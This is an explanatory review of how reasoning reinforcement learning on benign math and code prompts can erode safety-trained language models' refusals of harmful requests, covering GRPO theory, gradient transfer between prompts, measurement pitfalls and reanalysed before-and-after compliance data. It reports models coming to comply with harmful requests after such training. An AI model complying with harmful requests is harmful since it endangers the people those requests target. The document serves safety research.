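# How task-only rewards on benign prompts change language model responses to harmful requests

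## Refusal, reasoning training and the open question

Companies that offer large language models as chat assistants train them to decline harmful requests, such as a request for instructions on identity theft. Researchers call this refusal. It differs from abstention, in which the model declines because the question has no answer or the model does not know it.

Many developers now add a training stage that gets models to work through problems at length before answering. Its best-known form is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), also called "reasoning RL", which uses tasks whose answers a program can check, mostly in math and code. The tasks are harmless and the reward has no term for safety, but some models refuse harmful requests less often afterwards. Researchers disagree about how common and how large this change is, and about why rewarding correct math answers would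 affect refusal.

### Where refusal comes from

A base model has only been pretrained on large amounts of text. Given a harmful question, it may produce an answer, a refusal, or a list of similar questions, because all of these follow such questions somewhere in ordinary text. Safety training makes refusal more likely. Developers usually fine-tune the model on example conversations that contain refusals, then run reinforcement learning in which a second model scores its responses to harmful prompts. *DeepSeek-R1* (DeepSeek-AI, 2025) describes this kind of reinforcement learning. The company assembled 106,000 prompts with responses labeled safe or unsafe, trained a scoring model on the labels, and used the scores late in DeepSeek-R1's training, on data that included 12,000 questions about harmlessness. OpenAI instead trained GPT-OSS-20B to recall written safety policies and reason about them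 before answering. In both cases, the training data contain harmful prompts, and the score depends on how the model handles them.

Safety training changes the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output, rather than adding a separate filter. The change makes a refusing opening more likely after a harmful prompt. The opening matters because each token depends on the ones before it, so an answer usually follows "Sure, here is" and a refusal usually follows "Sorry, I can't". *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) points out that an ordinary chat model cannot deliberate first, because its first tokens are already the beginning of the reply that the user sees. The choice between refusing and complying is therefore made at the boundary between prompt and response. This is consistent with earlier work, which found that safety training acts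 mainly on the first few output tokens.

A reasoning model writes a thinking block, sometimes thousands of tokens long, before its final answer. The choice between refusing and complying can now occur before the block, anywhere inside it, or at the transition from the block to the answer.

### One step of reasoning RL

Most of the work on language models uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced. DeepSeek-R1-Zero is a good worked example because DeepSeek-AI trained it with reasoning RL alone and published the settings.

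Each training step begins with 32 questions. The current model writes 16 responses to each, and a rule checks all 512. For a math problem, the model has to put its final answer in a prescribed place, and the rule awards 1 if it matches the reference answer and 0 otherwise. For a coding problem, the rule runs the program against test cases. The reasoning that led to the answer does not affect the score.

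Next the algorithm turns the rewards within each group into advantages. If the $G$ responses to one question earned rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of response $i$ is

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Suppose that 4 of the 16 responses are correct. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation about 0.43, so each correct response gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. A response that declines to solve the problem receives a reward of 0, like a wrong answer, so its advantage is also about −0.58. When all 16 responses are right, or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the rewards for that question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that dividing by the standard deviation has the side effect of producing large advantages in lopsided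 groups. For example, a single correct response among 16 gets about +3.87.

The update then changes the weights so as to increase the objective

$$\mathcal{J}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\varepsilon, 1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big) - \beta\, \mathbb{D}_{KL}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here $\theta$ denotes the model's weights and $\pi_\theta$ its probability distribution over responses. The ratio $\rho_i = \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)/\pi_{\theta_{\mathrm{old}}}(o_i \mid q)$ compares the probability of response $o_i$ to question $q$ under the updated weights with its probability under the weights that generated it. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely, while clipping removes the incentive to move any ratio far from 1 in a single update.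 When the reward depends only on the final answer, every token of a response receives the same advantage, so training reinforces the opening words and tone of a correct solution as well as its algebra.

The last term is the KL penalty. The Kullback–Leibler divergence $\mathbb{D}_{KL}$ measures how far the model's output distribution has moved from that of a reference model, usually the starting model, and the coefficient $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. GRPO estimates the divergence on the sampled responses by averaging $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta - \log(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}/\pi_\theta) - 1$, which is zero where the two models agree and positive elsewhere. The penalty therefore applies to the training questions and does not directly constrain the model's behavior on other inputs. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?*, Kini, Reddy and colleagues (2026) raise the related concern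 that a limit on the average divergence may not prevent harmful changes on rare or unusual inputs.

The KL penalty is often weak even on the training questions. Its coefficient was 0.04 in *DeepSeekMath* and 0.001 for R1-Zero. DeepSeek-AI also replaced R1-Zero's reference model with the latest version every 400 steps, so for most of the 10,400 steps the penalty only discouraged drift from a recent version of the model. *AgentMath* (2025) and *Implicit Hierarchical GRPO* (2026) omit the penalty altogether, the former to allow more exploration. A claim that the KL penalty protects refusal is therefore incomplete without the coefficient and the reference model.

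R1-Zero also received a format reward for placing its reasoning inside a designated pair of tags. DeepSeek-AI weighted this reward and the correctness reward equally. A short template before every question described an assistant that first thinks and then answers. A task-only reward scores correctness, and sometimes format, but not safety.

### The question

DeepSeek-AI's reasoning data consist of 26,000 math problems, 17,000 coding problems, 22,000 multiple-choice science questions and 15,000 logic problems. The objective above averages over these questions. A request for help with identity theft is not among them, so the model never writes a response to it during training, no rule scores one, and the request contributes nothing to the gradient, the direction in which the update moves the weights. GRPO can also be used for safety training, with different prompts and a different reward. *Rethinking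 GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (2026) applies it to harmful prompts with a reward of 1 or 0 for safety.

Refusal can still change, because the model uses the same weights for every prompt. Li, Pandey and Chen (2026), in *Wrong the Same Way*, give the exact relation, which they credit to earlier work. For a model that follows the gradient of the average reward in very small steps, with no KL penalty, the log-probability of response $y$ to prompt $x$ changes at the rate

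$$\frac{d \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{dt} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{q} \mathbb{E}_{o}\Big[\big(r(q,o) - \bar{r}(q)\big)\, K_\theta(x, y;\, q, o)\Big]$$

The sum runs over the $N$ training prompts $q$, and the expectation is over the model's responses $o$ to each prompt. The difference between the reward $r(q,o)$ and the model's average reward $\bar{r}(q)$ on that prompt is the advantage before division by the standard deviation. The kernel $K_\theta$ is the inner product of two gradients, and it is positive when a small weight change that makes $o$ more likely after $q$ also makes $y$ more likely after $x$. Li and colleagues apply the formula to prompts in the training set, but it follows from the chain rule, so it also holds for prompts outside it. If $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ is a refusal, the refusal becomes less likely when, on balance, the math responses that earn reward are the ones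 whose gradients point away from refusing. If each prompt had its own weights, $K_\theta$ would be zero between different prompts, and training on math would not change the refusal's probability.

The mathematical argument shows only that a change is possible. The reward alone doesn't determine the change's size or direction, which also depend on how a particular model's weights connect solving an equation with refusing to explain how to commit identity theft. The competing explanations try to describe this connection.

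### Which training, and from which starting model

Much of the evidence on "reasoning models" comes from models that were trained by distillation and never went through reasoning RL. In distillation, a teacher model writes reasoning traces, and supervised training, which uses no reward, makes the student more likely to reproduce them token by token. The student learns to imitate everything in the traces, including their tone and how they approach a request. In reasoning RL, the model learns from its own text, and the advantage determines whether a given response becomes more or less likely. If a teacher treats all questions as puzzles, a distilled student can learn to do the same directly from the traces, whereas a math reward would affect refusal only indirectly.

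The names of DeepSeek-AI's smaller models can easily mislead. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B is named after a model trained by reinforcement learning, but DeepSeek-AI made it by supervised training of Llama-3.1-8B on about 800,000 samples from DeepSeek-R1, and added no reinforcement learning. Three of the four reasoning models that Yamaguchi and colleagues study were distilled. The fourth, GPT-OSS-20B, did go through reinforcement learning, but with a judge that rewarded safe behavior, so none of the four isolates the effect of a task-only reward. Neither does DeepSeek-R1, because its last phase of training included the safety scores described above.

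Kini and colleagues separate three routes from a chat model to a reasoning model: supervised training on reasoning traces, GRPO-style reinforcement learning, and distillation from a stronger teacher. Only reinforcement learning uses a reward, so the other two belong together when studying the effect of a task-only reward. Distillation studies are still useful comparisons, particularly when the starting model had safety training and the traces are benign. *Mitigating Reasoning-Induced Misalignment via Safety-Direction Penalty* (2026) uses this set-up, training safety-trained Qwen2.5 models on 10,000 distilled examples. A keyword screen flagged 146 of the examples, nearly all for the word "ricin" in science problems, and none contained harmful instructions.

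The starting model matters as much as the training method. Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) explain in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, the peer-reviewed account, that R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base and that DeepSeek-AI deliberately skipped supervised fine-tuning before the reinforcement learning. The base model did not reliably refuse harmful requests to begin with. If R1-Zero answers them after training, that may be cause for concern about releasing it, but it is not evidence that reasoning RL removed anything. Llama-3.1-8B is also a base model, so comparing the distilled model built on it with the safety-trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct mixes the effect of the reasoning traces with the absence of Meta's safety training.

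The informative comparison is between a safety-trained model before and after reasoning RL with a task-only reward. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (Cho, Song and colleagues, 2025) includes such comparisons, for example Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct before and after GRPO on math, alongside runs that start from base models. Averaging the two kinds of run would be uninformative because they test different things.

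### How researchers measure refusal

A test of refusal needs a set of harmful prompts, a model to respond to them, and a judge. The prompts come from public collections, five of which Yamaguchi and colleagues combined into 1,946 distinct prompts, some plainly harmful and some borderline. Cho and colleagues used sets ranging from 40 prompts on polarizing topics to 1,000 from a broad collection called BeaverTails. The judge is nearly always another language model or a trained classifier, which uses the prompt and the response to decide whether the response is harmful. The harmful-compliance rate is the share of harmful requests that get a harmful answer. Papers often call it the "attack success rate", even when the prompts are plain requests rather than attacks.

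Judges differ in what they measure. Cho and colleagues used two, a yes-or-no classifier from the HarmBench benchmark and a model that scores harm from 0 to 4. Yamaguchi and colleagues used StrongREJECT, which gives a score between 0 and 1 that combines whether the model refused with how specific and convincing its answer was. This score makes it harder to compare models before and after reasoning training. A model that has become better at solving problems may write more specific answers to the harmful requests it already answered, which would raise its average score even if it still refused all the requests it refused before. The yes-or-no rate can make a weak model look safe, because a rambling or incoherent response doesn't count as a harmful answer even though it isn't a refusal.

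Most judges score only the final answer. Yamaguchi et al. and Kini et al. both exclude the thinking block, so a model that works out a harmful procedure in its reasoning and then declines counts as having refused. DeepSeek-AI's safety scores cover the reasoning as well.

Small test sets add noise. With 100 prompts, one response each and a true rate of 20%, the standard error is 4 percentage points, and with 40 prompts it is more than 6. The same model may also refuse a borderline request on one attempt and answer it on the next, so Yamaguchi and colleagues drew up to 25 responses per prompt. Judges can add error too. Tu, Wu and colleagues (2025) warn in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* that small changes in how researchers set up a language-model judge can shift results by as much as the differences under study.

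### Five explanations

Several of the following explanations could be true at once. They all depend on the model using the same weights for every prompt, because otherwise math training could not affect its responses to other prompts. They differ mainly in what would carry over from the math training.

A reward that gives no credit for declining may teach a model an attempt disposition, a general tendency to try to complete whatever task the prompt sets. This tendency would extend from math problems to harmful requests and to questions on which the model used to abstain. Tu and colleagues call the conversion of abstentions into answers "attempt inflation". If this explanation is right, abstention and refusal should fall together during training, and rewarding abstention on unanswerable questions should restore some refusals of harmful requests. A model that stops abstaining but still refuses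 harmful requests as often as before would be evidence against the explanation.

Training may also change the format of the model's responses and its persona, the consistent character those responses express. Because every token of a correct solution receives that solution's advantage, training could reinforce the manner of a problem solver and weaken that of the cautious assistant that safety training produced. If so, the reasoning text on harmful requests should read like the start of a worked solution, and a system prompt or output format that restores the assistant's role should restore refusals without any change to the weights. If refusals stay just as rare under every prompt and format, persona is a poor explanation.

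In entropy collapse, a model's output probability concentrates on a few responses during reinforcement learning. If this spreads to harmful prompts, a model that used to refuse in some samples could stop refusing. Refusals should then decline in step with entropy, mostly on borderline requests, and training that keeps entropy up should preserve them. A drop in refusals without a drop in entropy on the same prompts would count against this explanation. The explanation also has to show why the model would collapse onto compliance, since collapse onto refusal is equally possible in principle.

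The thinking block may displace the model's early decision about whether to refuse. Safety training made refusing words more likely at the start of the response, but a reasoning model starts with its reasoning and may have written several paragraphs toward a solution by the time it reaches its answer. If this explanation is right, an empty thinking block will bring refusals back in the same model, and swapping the first sentences of the reasoning will change whether it refuses. The explanation cannot account for any model that refuses less even when it answers immediately.

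Finally, reasoning and refusal may depend on the same representations or weights, so that training on math damages refusal as a side effect. If so, math training should weaken or turn the model's refusal direction, a vector in its activations (the intermediate values it computes) that separates refused from answered prompts. Or it should change the model's safety-critical parameters, weights whose removal lowers refusal much more than general ability, and freezing those weights during training should protect refusal. If a model refuses less while both the direction and the weights remain intact, the more likely explanations are the text it writes before its answer and the role it adopts.

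## Theory: what a reward for math predicts for harmful prompts

Cho and colleagues give the best-developed argument that reasoning RL should not change refusal. They derive the model that training with a task-only reward and a KL penalty would produce at its optimum, and how safe that model's responses would be. Their derivation holds for prompts in the training set, which usually doesn't include harmful requests. For those requests, the relevant calculation is how a single weight update on a math problem changes the model's response to a prompt that training never used.

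### The optimum for a single prompt

Cho and colleagues treat a response as two steps. Given a prompt $x$, the model picks a path $r$ from a finite set, and then it writes tokens along that path. One path might be a refusal and another a worked answer. Each path has a success rate $g_x(r)$, the chance that the response earns the reward, and a safety rate $s_x(r)$, the chance that the response is safe. They assume that training changes how often the model takes each path but not each path's success rate or safety rate. This assumption excludes, for example, a model that complies as often as before but whose harmful answers become more usable.

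Under this assumption the optimal policy is

$$p^\star(r \mid x) = \frac{e^{g_x(r)/\beta}\; p_{\mathrm{ref}}(r \mid x)}{Z(x)}$$

where $p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the starting model's distribution over paths, $\beta$ is the KL coefficient and $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Every path keeps its starting probability, multiplied by a weight that grows exponentially with its success rate. A small $\beta$ makes the weight very sensitive to small differences in success.

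The change in safety follows directly. With $w_x(r) = e^{g_x(r)/\beta}$ for the weight,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^\star}[s_x] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[s_x] = \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\mathrm{ref}}(s_x, w_x)}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w_x]}$$

Cho and colleagues state this theorem as an upper bound on the size of the change, but their proof establishes the equality, which also gives the direction. Average safety falls if more successful paths tend to be less safe. If success and safety are statistically independent across paths, the covariance is zero and average safety does not change. They suggest that a well-designed reward, such as one that is zero outside the targeted tasks, achieves this independence.

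### A harmful question inside the training set

Suppose a set of science questions includes one about making a toxin, and the question has a checkable answer. The starting model refuses to answer it 90% of the time. Refusing never earns the reward, complying earns it 20% of the time, and $\beta$ is 0.1. These numbers are only an illustration.

| Path | Starting probability | Success rate | Weight $e^{g/\beta}$ | Probability at the optimum |
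|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse | 0.90 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.55 |
| Comply | 0.10 | 0.2 | 7.39 | 0.45 |

The normalizer is $0.9 \times 1 + 0.1 \times 7.39 = 1.64$, so the probability of refusal falls from 0.9 to $0.9/1.64 \approx 0.55$. The covariance formula gives the same change, since the covariance is −0.575 and $-0.575/1.64 \approx -0.35$.

When independence fails, Cho and colleagues show that the change in safety is at most $\sqrt{\chi^2(\pi^\star \| \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$, where the $\chi^2$ divergence is the starting model's average of $(p^\star/p_{\mathrm{ref}} - 1)^2$. In the example, the ratio $p^\star/p_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is 0.61 for refusing and 4.51 for complying, so the divergence is 1.37 and the bound is 1.17. This bound doesn't narrow the possible change, because a probability can't change by more than 1. It is loose because the proof replaces the average of $s_x^2$ with its maximum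 of 1. Subtracting the mean safety first would multiply the bound by the standard deviation of safety, here 0.3, and give 0.35, which is the actual change. But even the sharper bound requires knowing how far the model has moved on the harmful prompt, which is what needs to be predicted.

The choice of $\beta$ matters a great deal because the optimum depends only on the ratio of the success gap to $\beta$. Cho and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001 for the 7B model and 0.001 for the 32B model in their training runs. At 0.0001, a success gap of 0.0002 is enough to cut refusal from 90% to 55%, and a gap of 0.2 would give complying a weight of $e^{2000}$. Taken literally, the theorem predicts that refusal disappears on any training prompt where complying is rewarded even slightly more often than refusing.

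Real runs stop far short of that optimum. Cho and colleagues stopped training early, and their 7B model's accuracy on grade-school math fell from 91.4% to 90.4%, which is not what we would expect from a policy that had put all its probability on the most successful paths. With a KL coefficient this small, the number and size of the updates limit how much the policy changes far more than the penalty does.

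### A harmful question outside the training set

The proof splits the training objective into a separate problem for each prompt, and the distribution over paths can be chosen freely in each. If no response to a harmful request earns a reward, every weight is $e^0 = 1$, so the optimal policy for that request matches the starting model.

That conclusion is right if the training set contains the request and every response to it gets the same reward. The KL penalty is then the only term that depends on how the model responds, and it has a unique minimum at the starting behavior. If the request isn't in the training set, the objective has no reward or KL term for it, so refusing as before and complying every time are equally optimal. The formula gives "no change" for such a request only because the derivation assumes the model can adjust its response to each prompt independently, which means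 training on math can't affect its responses to other prompts.

The theorem does not explain why Cho and colleagues found little average change in harmfulness after reasoning RL. A developer could make the theorem relevant by adding harmful prompts to the training batches with a constant reward. The advantages on those prompts would all be zero, but the KL penalty would still apply to them, and a large enough coefficient would preserve the model's refusals.

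### How an update on math reaches another prompt

Li and colleagues' formula gives the rate at which math training changes the log-probability of a response $y$ to another prompt $x$. For a single gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ on $N$ math prompts, with $G$ sampled responses to each and no KL penalty, the corresponding change is

$$\Delta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \approx \frac{\eta}{NG}\sum_{q}\sum_{i=1}^{G} A_i(q)\, \big\langle \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x),\ \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(o_i \mid q)\big\rangle$$

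*TraPO* (2025) derives how a GRPO update on one question affects a response to another. *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) proves a version of this result for the choice between two verdicts. It holds for any item, including items outside the batch.

When $x$ is a harmful request and $y$ a refusal, the KL penalty adds an inner product of the same kind, between the refusal's gradient and the penalty's gradient on the math prompts. The penalty can therefore restore refusal only to the extent that undoing the changes on math also undoes the change on the harmful request.

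Because the advantages within a group add up to zero, any gradient component shared by all the responses to a problem cancels. *SFT Conflicts, RL Coexists* (2026) builds on this by assuming that each response's gradient consists of a direction shared across tasks plus a residual specific to the response. Supervised training keeps the shared direction, so its gradients on different tasks stay aligned. Under GRPO the shared direction cancels, and one task affects another only through any correlation between the residuals.

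Because the advantages in a group cancel, math rewards can teach a disposition to attempt problems only through groups that contain both attempts and refusals. Take the group from the previous section, in which 4 of 16 responses are correct. If all 16 attempt the problem, the advantages of the attempts sum to zero and the group doesn't push the model toward attempting. If two of the incorrect responses decline instead, the 14 attempts have a total advantage of +1.15 and the two refusals have a total of −1.15, so the group does push the model toward attempting.

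Bottman and Oblomkov's lemma makes this quantitative for GRPO without the division by the standard deviation. If the model opens a response in a particular way with probability $h$, and responses with that opening earn $\Delta\mu$ more reward on average, the expected push on the opening's log-odds from a group of $n$ responses is proportional to

$$(n-1)\, h(1-h)\, \Delta\mu$$

With 16 responses and a quarter of attempts succeeding, the push is 0.94 when the model attempts half of the problems and 0.04 when it attempts 99% of them. A chat model that already tries nearly every math problem therefore learns little about attempting from the choice between trying and declining. Correct solutions may still differ from incorrect ones in tone or confidence, and those differences do not cancel.

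The same calculation quantifies the difference between distillation and reasoning RL. Supervised training on a trace with a given opening pushes up that opening's log-odds in proportion to $1-h$, even if the student rarely used it before. For an opening with $h = 0.01$ that earns 0.25 more reward, the push per response is 0.99 in supervised training and about 0.002 in GRPO. A distilled model can learn such an opening within a few updates, whereas a model trained with RL must first sample it by chance.

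### A toy model with shared weights

A model with two weights is enough to show transfer without any harmful prompt in training. It is an illustration, and its numbers do not come from a real language model. Let the probability that the model attempts a request be

$$P(\text{attempt} \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-w \cdot \phi(x)}}$$

where the first feature in $\phi(x)$ measures how much the prompt resembles a solvable task, and the second measures how harmful it is. The starting weights are $w = (2, -3)$. A math problem has features $(1, 0)$, so its log-odds are 2 and the model attempts it 88% of the time. A harmful request with features $(0.3, 1)$ has log-odds of $0.6 - 3 = -2.4$, which is an 8% chance of an attempt.

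Training on math changes only the first weight, because the second feature is zero on every math prompt. Suppose it raises the first weight to 5.

| Prompt | Features | Attempts before | Attempts after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math problem | (1, 0) | 88% | 99% |
| Harmful request | (0.3, 1) | 8% | 18% |
| Harmful request, no overlap with math | (0, 1) | 5% | 5% |
| Harmful request, negative overlap | (−0.3, 1) | 3% | 1% |
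| Borderline request | (0.3, 0.2) | 50% | 71% |

The weight on harmfulness stays at −3 throughout, and the toy model detects harm as well as it did before. It complies more than twice as often because a competing consideration has become stronger. Finding that a real model still had its internal signal for harm after math training would therefore not show that the training hadn't affected refusal.

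The log-odds rise by exactly 0.9 for both requests, but the probability rises by 21 percentage points for the borderline request and by 10 for the plainly harmful one. Any explanation that involves a modest, uniform shift in log-odds predicts the largest changes on borderline prompts, so a decline concentrated there is weak evidence for entropy collapse in particular.

A KL penalty would barely slow this change. The divergence from the starting model on math prompts is about 0.10, which lowers the reward by 0.0001 at a coefficient of 0.001. The divergence on the harmful request is only 0.05, so even a penalty that covered that request would need a much larger coefficient to matter. The change does slow as the updates toward attempting get smaller. With a constant success rate, raising the first weight from 2 to 5 takes about ten times as many updates as raising it from 2 to 3, and at 3 the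 model already attempts the harmful request 11% of the time.

Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, prove the general relation behind this example. In their model, a policy first selects a strategy $z$ and then produces an answer, and the probability of each strategy is a softmax of linear functions of fixed features. If the training prompts $x_i$ have orthogonal features, then after any amount of training the policy on a new prompt $x'$ satisfies

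$$\pi_t(z \mid x') \propto \pi_0(z \mid x') \prod_i \left[\frac{\pi_t(z \mid x_i)}{\pi_0(z \mid x_i)}\right]^{c(x', x_i)}, \qquad c(x', x_i) = \frac{\langle \phi(x'), \phi(x_i)\rangle}{\|\phi(x_i)\|^2}$$

The exponent $c$ is the overlap between the new prompt and a training prompt. In the toy model, $c$ is 0.3. Math training there multiplies the odds of attempting a math problem by $e^3 \approx 20$, so it multiplies the odds of attempting the harmful request by $20^{0.3} \approx 2.5$.

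Cheng and colleagues also derive the policy that training converges to as the KL coefficient goes to zero. On a new prompt, this is the starting policy restricted to the strategies with the most support from training, where each training prompt counts in proportion to its overlap with the new one. Suppose that the only strategies are attempting and refusing, and that attempting is the valid one for every math problem. Then any positive total overlap, however small, eventually removes refusal, and any negative total overlap removes compliance. Cho and colleagues' formula predicts no change on the same prompt, because it does not let prompts share weights. Neither result describes a run that stops after a few hundred steps, where the outcome also depends on the size of the overlap, which theory does not supply.

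### Measurements of transfer between prompts

Several works from 2026 measure this kind of transfer directly, but none measures it for refusal. *Prompt Interference in LLM Post-Training* (Barakat, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) defines the interference between two prompts as the inner product of the gradients of their success probabilities. If it is negative, a small update that helps with one prompt hurts on the other. The paper estimates these gradients for the final hidden layer of two distilled models, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, on competition math problems. Problems that the models rarely solved tended to have gradients opposed to the average gradient. Easy problems outnumbered hard ones by more than five to one, so the average mostly reflects the easy problems.

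They then trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B-Instruct with reinforcement learning under an objective that counts a problem as solved if any of eight attempts succeeds, which gives extra weight to hard problems. Over five runs of 500 steps, the share of problems solved within eight attempts rose by 1.65 percentage points, while single-attempt accuracy fell by 2.40 points. The cosine between the gradients of the eight-attempt and single-attempt objectives fell from slightly positive to −0.25, as the interference account predicts. Improving on some prompts can evidently worsen performance on others, even when all are math problems with the same kind of reward.

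Bottman and Oblomkov report the most striking case of transfer to prompts outside the training set. They asked small models whether a Python function was correct. Answering "correct" always earned a fixed reward, and answering "buggy" earned a larger one if the model also gave an input on which the function failed. Before reinforcement learning, they measured how strongly updates on one class of programs would affect the verdict on the other. An update on correct programs moved the verdict on buggy programs almost as far as an update on buggy programs did: 0.89 times as far in a fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Coder-3B-Instruct and 0.99 times as far in a fine-tuned Phi-3.5-mini.

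Bottman and Oblomkov then trained the Qwen coder with GRPO on buggy programs only. The share of correct programs that it called correct fell from 80% before training to 42% after 10 steps, 2% after 20 and 0% after 30. A KL penalty with a coefficient of 0.001 on the training prompts did not prevent this. When training also included correct programs, at the same payoffs, the model still called 97% of them correct after 100 steps. This was a single run, but it shows that a task-only reward can erase a behavior within 30 steps on prompts that never appear in training.

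The comparison between correct and buggy programs is probably close to the worst case for transfer, because the programs differ by a single edit and the verdicts on both use the same two words. A math problem and a request for help with identity theft have far less in common, and the math training data contains nothing like a refusal unless the model sometimes declines to solve a problem.

The direction of transfer also depends on the starting model. Cheng and colleagues trained Qwen3-14B-Base and Gemma-3-12B-IT with GRPO on the same 48,000 math problems for 200 steps. Both improved at math, but on many other tasks their scores moved in opposite directions. On BoxNet, for example, Qwen's single-attempt accuracy rose from 3.8% to 9.9% while Gemma's fell. Supervised training on 40,000 math demonstrations, at a learning rate fifty times higher, made Gemma worse on every type of task outside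 math. These tests measure ability rather than refusal, and Qwen3-14B-Base had no safety training to lose. Still, given these results, it seems unlikely that math RL affects refusal the same way across model families.

In robotics, *The Low-Rank Structure of VLA Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares policies trained separately on ten manipulation tasks. Tasks with more closely aligned weight updates also had more similar patterns of transfer, with an average rank correlation of 0.50. The analysis uses the absolute value of the alignment, so it does not show whether training on one task helps or harms another, which is what matters for refusal.

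Bottman and Oblomkov's procedure would be easy to apply to refusal. A researcher could take a safety-trained model before reasoning RL, compute the gradient of its log-odds of refusing on a set of harmful prompts, and take the inner product of that gradient with the average GRPO update from a math dataset. A negative value would predict that refusal falls at first. The prediction would be less reliable later in training, because the gradients change with the weights. Even over runs of 100 steps with measured couplings, Bottman and Oblomkov's calculation placed the turning point in the model's behavior 4 to 8 steps too early. DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training run was much longer, at 10,400 steps.

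## Before-and-after tests of refusal

Theory doesn't predict the size or direction of the change, and two sets of before-and-after results seem to contradict each other. Cho and colleagues found that the harmful-compliance rate fell by about 3 percentage points on average after reasoning RL. *Self-Jailbreaking* (Yong and Bach, 2025) reports rates under 5% before reasoning training and between 60% and 95% after it. Most of the models in *Self-Jailbreaking* learned from another model's reasoning traces, which explains much of the difference between the two sets of results, but probably not all of it.

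### Six runs of reasoning RL, pooled

Cho and colleagues compared six models trained by reasoning RL with their starting models. They trained three themselves, using GRPO for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, and the related algorithm REINFORCE++ for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model specialized in math. The other three were already public. Two came from the SimpleRL-Zoo project, which trained Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-7B on math, and the third was CodeR1, which is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct trained on coding problems. For contrast, they included OpenThinker-32B and s1.1-32B, both made by supervised training of Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on reasoning traces.

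Each model answered 1,418 harmful prompts, which included the BeaverTails prompts, the prompts on polarizing topics, 178 hate-speech instructions, 100 prompts about physical safety and 100 harmful questions. For every prompt, the researchers subtracted the starting model's result from the trained model's. With the yes-or-no classifier, the average difference was −0.032 after reasoning RL (95% confidence interval −0.041 to −0.023) and +0.248 after supervised training (0.227 to 0.267). With the model that scores harm from 0 to 4, the averages were −0.019 and +0.828.

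Cho and colleagues used a one-sided test of whether harm had increased. For reasoning RL, the p-values were 0.971 for the score and 1.000 for the rate, and they conclude that reasoning RL maintains safety. But a p-value near 1 in this test only means that harm decreased on average. The confidence interval for the rate excludes zero, so a two-sided test would have found a significant decrease. Showing that nothing changed requires choosing a margin in advance and finding that the whole interval lies inside it.

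The interval also reflects only the variation between prompts, because its sample is more than 8,000 prompt comparisons rather than the six training runs that produced them. Those runs had very different results. With the run as the unit, the same average has an interval of roughly −0.13 to +0.07, which is too wide for a developer to predict whether the next run will make a model safer or less safe.

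### The same runs by starting model

Cho and colleagues also report each model's rate on each prompt set. The table below averages those rates over all 1,418 prompts. Together, the six reinforcement learning rows reproduce the pooled decrease of about 3 points.

| Starting model | Training | Harmful compliance before | After | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO on code (CodeR1) | 14.5% | 15.2% | +0.6 |
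| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | GRPO on math | 14.5% | 16.9% | +2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | GRPO on math | 9.8% | 13.8% | +4.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B (base) | GRPO on math | 26.0% | 28.6% | +2.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | GRPO on math | 59.8% | 51.0% | −8.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (base) | REINFORCE++ on math | 59.8% | 39.4% | −20.4 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (OpenThinker-32B) | 9.8% | 25.0% | +15.2 |
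| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct | Supervised (s1.1-32B) | 9.8% | 44.1% | +34.3 |

The whole decrease comes from the two runs that started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B. In the other four runs, harmful compliance rose by an average of 2.4 points. Qwen2.5-Math-7B gave harmful answers to 63% of the BeaverTails prompts before any reinforcement learning, so there were few refusals for the training to remove.

It may not have learned to refuse, either. After REINFORCE++, its rate on BeaverTails fell from 0.626 to 0.380, but its average harm score only went from 2.90 to 2.76. It may simply have written vaguer answers, which the yes-or-no classifier doesn't count as harmful. (One table in the paper places this run under Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The pooled average comes out right only if the run started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, as the paper's list of models has it.)

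Among the safety-trained models, the 32B model changed most. Its rate on BeaverTails rose from 0.099 to 0.157, a difference of almost four standard errors even if we treat the two measurements as independent. Its rate hardly changed on the four smaller sets. The 7B model trained on math rose from 0.143 to 0.171 on BeaverTails, which suggests an increase but could be noise. The judges' results differ for CodeR1, whose rate was almost unchanged at 0.149 while its average harm score fell from 1.45 to 1.20.

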